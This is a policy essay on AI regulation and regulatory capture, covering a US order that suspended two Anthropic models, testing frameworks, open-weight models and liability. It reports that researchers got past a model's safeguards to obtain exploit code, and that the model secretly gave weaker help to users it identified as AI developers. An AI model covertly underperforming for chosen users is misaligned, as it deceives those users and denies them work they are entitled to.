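Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

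According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the most likely legal basis was a 2018 law under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never on this scale.

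Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works for an AI security startup, organised an open letter against the order. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that there was no evidence Amazon had got Fable 5 to do anything that Anthropic's older Opus models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and some Chinese models couldn't do. Anthropic's tests support his claim, since every model the company tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

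On this evidence, what Amazon found added almost no risk. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison covers only what Amazon extracted. Stamos himself thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws and very good at writing working attack code. Officials might have reasoned that someone who got past one of Fable 5's safeguards could get past the rest and reach those abilities. That would be a better argument for the order, but nobody could check it while the government kept its reasons secret.

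Stamos also objected that there was no written standard. He said that when the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it has to fix, but Anthropic knew neither. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best public model. The filter it added to satisfy the government blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more innocent coding requests, a smaller harm that its customers still bear. It is less clear who benefited. OpenAI had less chance to win Anthropic's customers because on June 26 it limited its own new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Stamos expected companies everywhere to start keeping an open-weight model as a backup,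 since the government could shut off a closed one without warning. If he was right, an order meant to prevent misuse helped open-weight models, which LeCun thought such rules would destroy.

### A licence in all but name

Ten days before the order restricting Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the restrictions on Anthropic made the voluntary scheme compulsory, because every other developer saw what could happen to a company that displeased the government. OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 until the administration reportedly approved a broad release in July.

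People with very different politics have described the result as compulsory in practice. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary" regime. Their agreement is some evidence, although they were all interpreting the same two episodes. The terms of the testing framework might settle the matter, but the administration reportedly completed it in August and did not release it. Allen (2026) reported in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models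 it covered.

The order is poor evidence that Anthropic had captured the government. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over AI safeguards. Adam Thierer, a technology policy specialist, said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". Stamos allowed that officials worried about cybersecurity might instead have overreacted to something they didn't fully understand.

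However, Sacks and LeCun had accused Anthropic of seeking capture, which it could have done without succeeding. Stamos thought Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself by presenting Mythos as far beyond every other model. If a company frightens officials to get its rivals regulated, the officials may restrict that company first. The same can happen to a company that honestly reports a danger, so the order does not show which of these Anthropic was doing.

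Anthropic may have gained more from the settlement than from anything before it. It promised the government early access to its strongest models, dedicated technical staff and computing power for tests. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft would score jailbreaks on four things: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily someone could find the technique.

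Measuring the gain over existing tools is sensible and would probably have spared Fable 5 in June. But some of the largest AI companies are writing a standard that officials could later apply to newcomers. Anthropic has also set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, which a startup with 20 employees could hardly match if the practice became compulsory.

Secrecy adds to the danger. Londoño pointed out that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back, which a large company can do much more easily than a small one. The Center for American Progress imagined a president approving one company's model while holding back a competitor's. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make such favouritism harder.

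### Anthropic's testing proposals

In June Anthropic (2026) also published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for mandatory testing. It covers biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Developers would test their models, publish the results and bring in an independent evaluator. If a developer committed a violation, a government agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more models until the violation was corrected. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared this with the way governments test aircraft.

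The rules would apply to a developer only if it trained a model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The table applies this test to four invented developers.

| Developer | Training operations | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 10²³ | None | $20 million | No |
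| Startup with a powerful open-weight model | 3 × 10²⁵ | $80 million | $400 million | No |
| Large company that gives its models away | 3 × 10²⁵ | $100 million | $5 billion | Yes |
| Large company that sells access to closed models | 10²⁷ | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

This is a real exemption for small competitors. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, said it was hard to imagine a startup reaching a similar $500 million threshold. WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could, since a leading model now costs billions of dollars to develop. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised €1 billion this year, but would stay exempt if it spread the spending over a few years and kept its revenue below the limit.

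The exemption also means that nobody would have to test the startup's model, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. In July, in a post on open-weight models published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" should go through mandatory testing, and that startups and universities could be exempt because their models are less capable. Their models usually are less capable, but the June framework would exempt these developers even when their models weren't. According to the framework, a threshold based on capability may eventually be needed. Such a threshold would cover the startup's dangerous model, but the startup would then have to pay for testing that Anthropic could afford much more easily. A government could avoid this by paying for small developers' tests.

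Open and closed models would face the same test, but it would probably burden open-model developers more, even though the rule never mentions openness. The agency would judge the risk from a model as released, taking its working safeguards into account. If two models were equally good at hacking, one could pass because its developer runs it on its own computers, filters requests and closes suspicious accounts. The other could fail because its developer publishes the weights and so can't do any of this. Whether that is unfair depends on how well the closed developer's safeguards work. Amazon had just found a way around some of Anthropic's safeguards.

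### The dispute over open-weight models

Amodei wrote the July post because US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reports that more than 50 technology companies had backed an open letter defending open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta supported the letter and Anthropic did not sign it, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Outlines its Position on Open-Weight AI* (2026). All three supporters are large companies, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

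Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that this one would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile states. This counts against the charge of capture, because he rejected the measure that would have helped his company most directly. He does support stricter limits on selling chips to China and action against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Both measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though his stated reason is to keep powerful AI away from authoritarian governments.

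Some advocates of open models object to anyone controlling access. At a trade fair in June, LeCun said "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie, and praised open models because developers can build new things on them. Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, thought the June events would push countries towards open alternatives that no company or government could cut off. Both were responding to restrictions on Anthropic's closed models, not to Anthropic's testing plan. Their argument would be much stronger against a ban on open models than against a test that most open models would pass.

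In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya supports a threshold with an exemption for smaller developers, but thinks AI labs should not set the threshold alone. It also doubts that closed weights would delay dangerous abilities for long, since states and other sophisticated groups can train or steal a model. Lawyers and security testers would be worse off without open models, because they often can't send confidential material to an outside company, and closed models may refuse even authorised tests of a client's defences.

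Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic want different rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. If shutting out smaller competitors were the main aim, OpenAI would have had as much reason as Anthropic to prefer the bill that costs more to comply with.

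### Three laws and what their drafts lost

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the core of each law requires developers to assess severe risks, reduce them, and publish a plan for doing so.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
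| Size threshold for the main duties | 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | 10²⁵ training operations, though regulators can add smaller models |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Not compulsory |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity | 72 hours | Depends on severity |

Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass the California and New York laws and SB 315 in Illinois. Anthropic called California's computing threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Its own proposal would set the threshold at a tenth of California's.

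CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry strongly opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislators dropped compulsory outside evaluation from RAISE after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California's legislators added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Only Illinois has since made outside evaluation compulsory.

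Large companies seem to have succeeded in weakening the rules, the kind of capture that most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had feared. There is less evidence of the other kind, in which the laws shut out small competitors, because the revenue threshold exempts most of them. The laws may still put medium-sized companies at a disadvantage, because one that has just crossed the threshold may have to pay to catch up with what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already do.

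Nobody appears to have published measured compliance costs for any of the three laws. Whatever the costs are, they jump when a company crosses the American revenue threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with a 15% profit margin that grew from $499 million in revenue to $501 million would earn an extra $300,000 in profit but have to spend $5 million on compliance. Duties that increased gradually with revenue would avoid this jump.

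These laws also leave out most of the misuse that has already happened. CSIS found that the American bills define catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill under which licensed outside assessors would review the largest developers, uses a similar definition but counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and wounded 27, so the shooting would fall well short of 50 even with injuries included. The scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds would have to be more than 13 times as large to qualify. The EU's wider definition includes violations of people's rights, so it is more likely to cover fake sexual images.

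### The fight over federal law

The next dispute is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. A bipartisan draft released in June would block state AI laws for three years. OpenAI has also published a plan for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan, found that the plan described preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors needed to make the rules work. If Congress enacted preemption first, companies could be free of state laws years before the federal replacement was ready.

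Anthropic opposes preemption of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework, and says that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally want that protection. But the framework would give companies 15 days to report a serious incident, five times as long as the New York law that Anthropic supported. If Congress adopted that deadline and overrode New York's, Anthropic would have more time to report than it has now.

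Both sides are spending money, which shows how much a company cares about a law but not its reasons for supporting or opposing it. Leading the Future, a political fund backed mainly by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million to promote policies friendly to the industry, and Meta has set up separate funds. Amodei promises "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and lost jobs.

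### When a company restricts access itself

A company can also limit competition without any law. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding unknown software flaws for general release. It gave access to a small group of organisations so that they could fix their systems before criminals obtained similar tools. The first companies to get access were all American technology firms, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026). The Bank of England had to press for British banks to be included, and European regulators complained that they could not judge how exposed their own banks were.

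Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, told Nolan that it made no sense for a few people at a private company to decide what happened to systems that everyone else relied on. He wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions, and an international agreement that included China. He thought open models with the same abilities could be even more dangerous once users had removed their safeguards, so he was not asking for open release.

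The restriction cost Anthropic sales, so greed alone does not explain it well. But it gave one company the power to decide which banks and software makers could find their flaws first. Even with wider access, large organisations would have kept some advantage. According to Stamos, the security company Palo Alto Networks said it had spent about $1 million running Mythos on its own code, more than many hospitals could afford. Bengio's agency could prioritise the organisations that most needed protection, but it would repeat the faults of the June order unless it published its reasons.

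Another restriction is harder to defend. When it was released, Anthropic's Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help to users it identified as developing advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would tell users when this happened (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*), but it kept the restriction. Ng objected that Anthropic was using safety to hinder potential competitors, although it had built its own business on research that others had published freely.

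Anthropic's safety argument is that automated AI research could worsen every other danger. But the people it restricted included possible competitors, and Anthropic alone decided what counted as dangerous. The Mythos restriction mainly kept a hacking tool from strangers, while this one also protected Anthropic's market position. An outside reviewer could compare the requests to which Fable 5 gave weakened answers with those it answered fully, to see whether the restrictions matched the danger of a request or its value to competitors.

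### Liability and other rules

Testing costs roughly the same however many customers a developer has, while liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, grows with the harm. Suppose a small developer has 1 million users and a large one has 1 billion. A compulsory test that costs each developer $5 million comes to $5 per user for the small one and half a cent for the large one. If both instead had to pay for harm averaging 50 cents per user, the small developer would owe $500,000 and the large one $500 million, and either could reduce what it owed by making its product safer.

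Stamos prefers liability or regulation aimed at companies that sell AI products to consumers, because he thinks most of the harm happens there. His examples include apps that make fake nude images and chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves. Many such products run on open-weight models, so rules for the leading laboratories would not cover them. A rule for whoever runs the app would apply to companies of any size and would not require the model's original developer to monitor anyone.

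Liability, too, favours large firms, since a single lawsuit can cost a startup more than it earns in a year. It is also a weak deterrent when the harm far exceeds the company's assets. A developer worth $10 million has little more to lose from a $1 billion disaster than from a $10 million one. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary harms, but no insurer could pay for a pandemic. It is therefore hard to avoid requiring some testing before release for the worst dangers, even if this favours companies that can afford it.

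Victims also have to prove what caused their harm, which is already difficult in the suits against OpenAI, where the company holds the chats. With an open-weight model on someone's own computer, there may be no record at all. Mishcon de Reya notes that there is no precedent on whether a developer is negligent if its open-weight model later enables a large attack. If courts held developers responsible for everything done with a downloaded copy, few would publish their weights. If they exempted open developers entirely, only closed developers would bear the cost of liability.

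The second half of Anthropic's framework proposes measures that would make attacks harder whether the attacker used Claude, an open-weight model or no AI. Companies selling synthetic DNA would screen their orders, and governments would pay to repair old software and help small hospitals and water utilities defend themselves. Taxpayers and DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost, so an AI company could not use these measures to burden a rival. But the public would be paying for defences against a danger that AI companies had helped to create, unless the government taxed those companies to recover some of the money.
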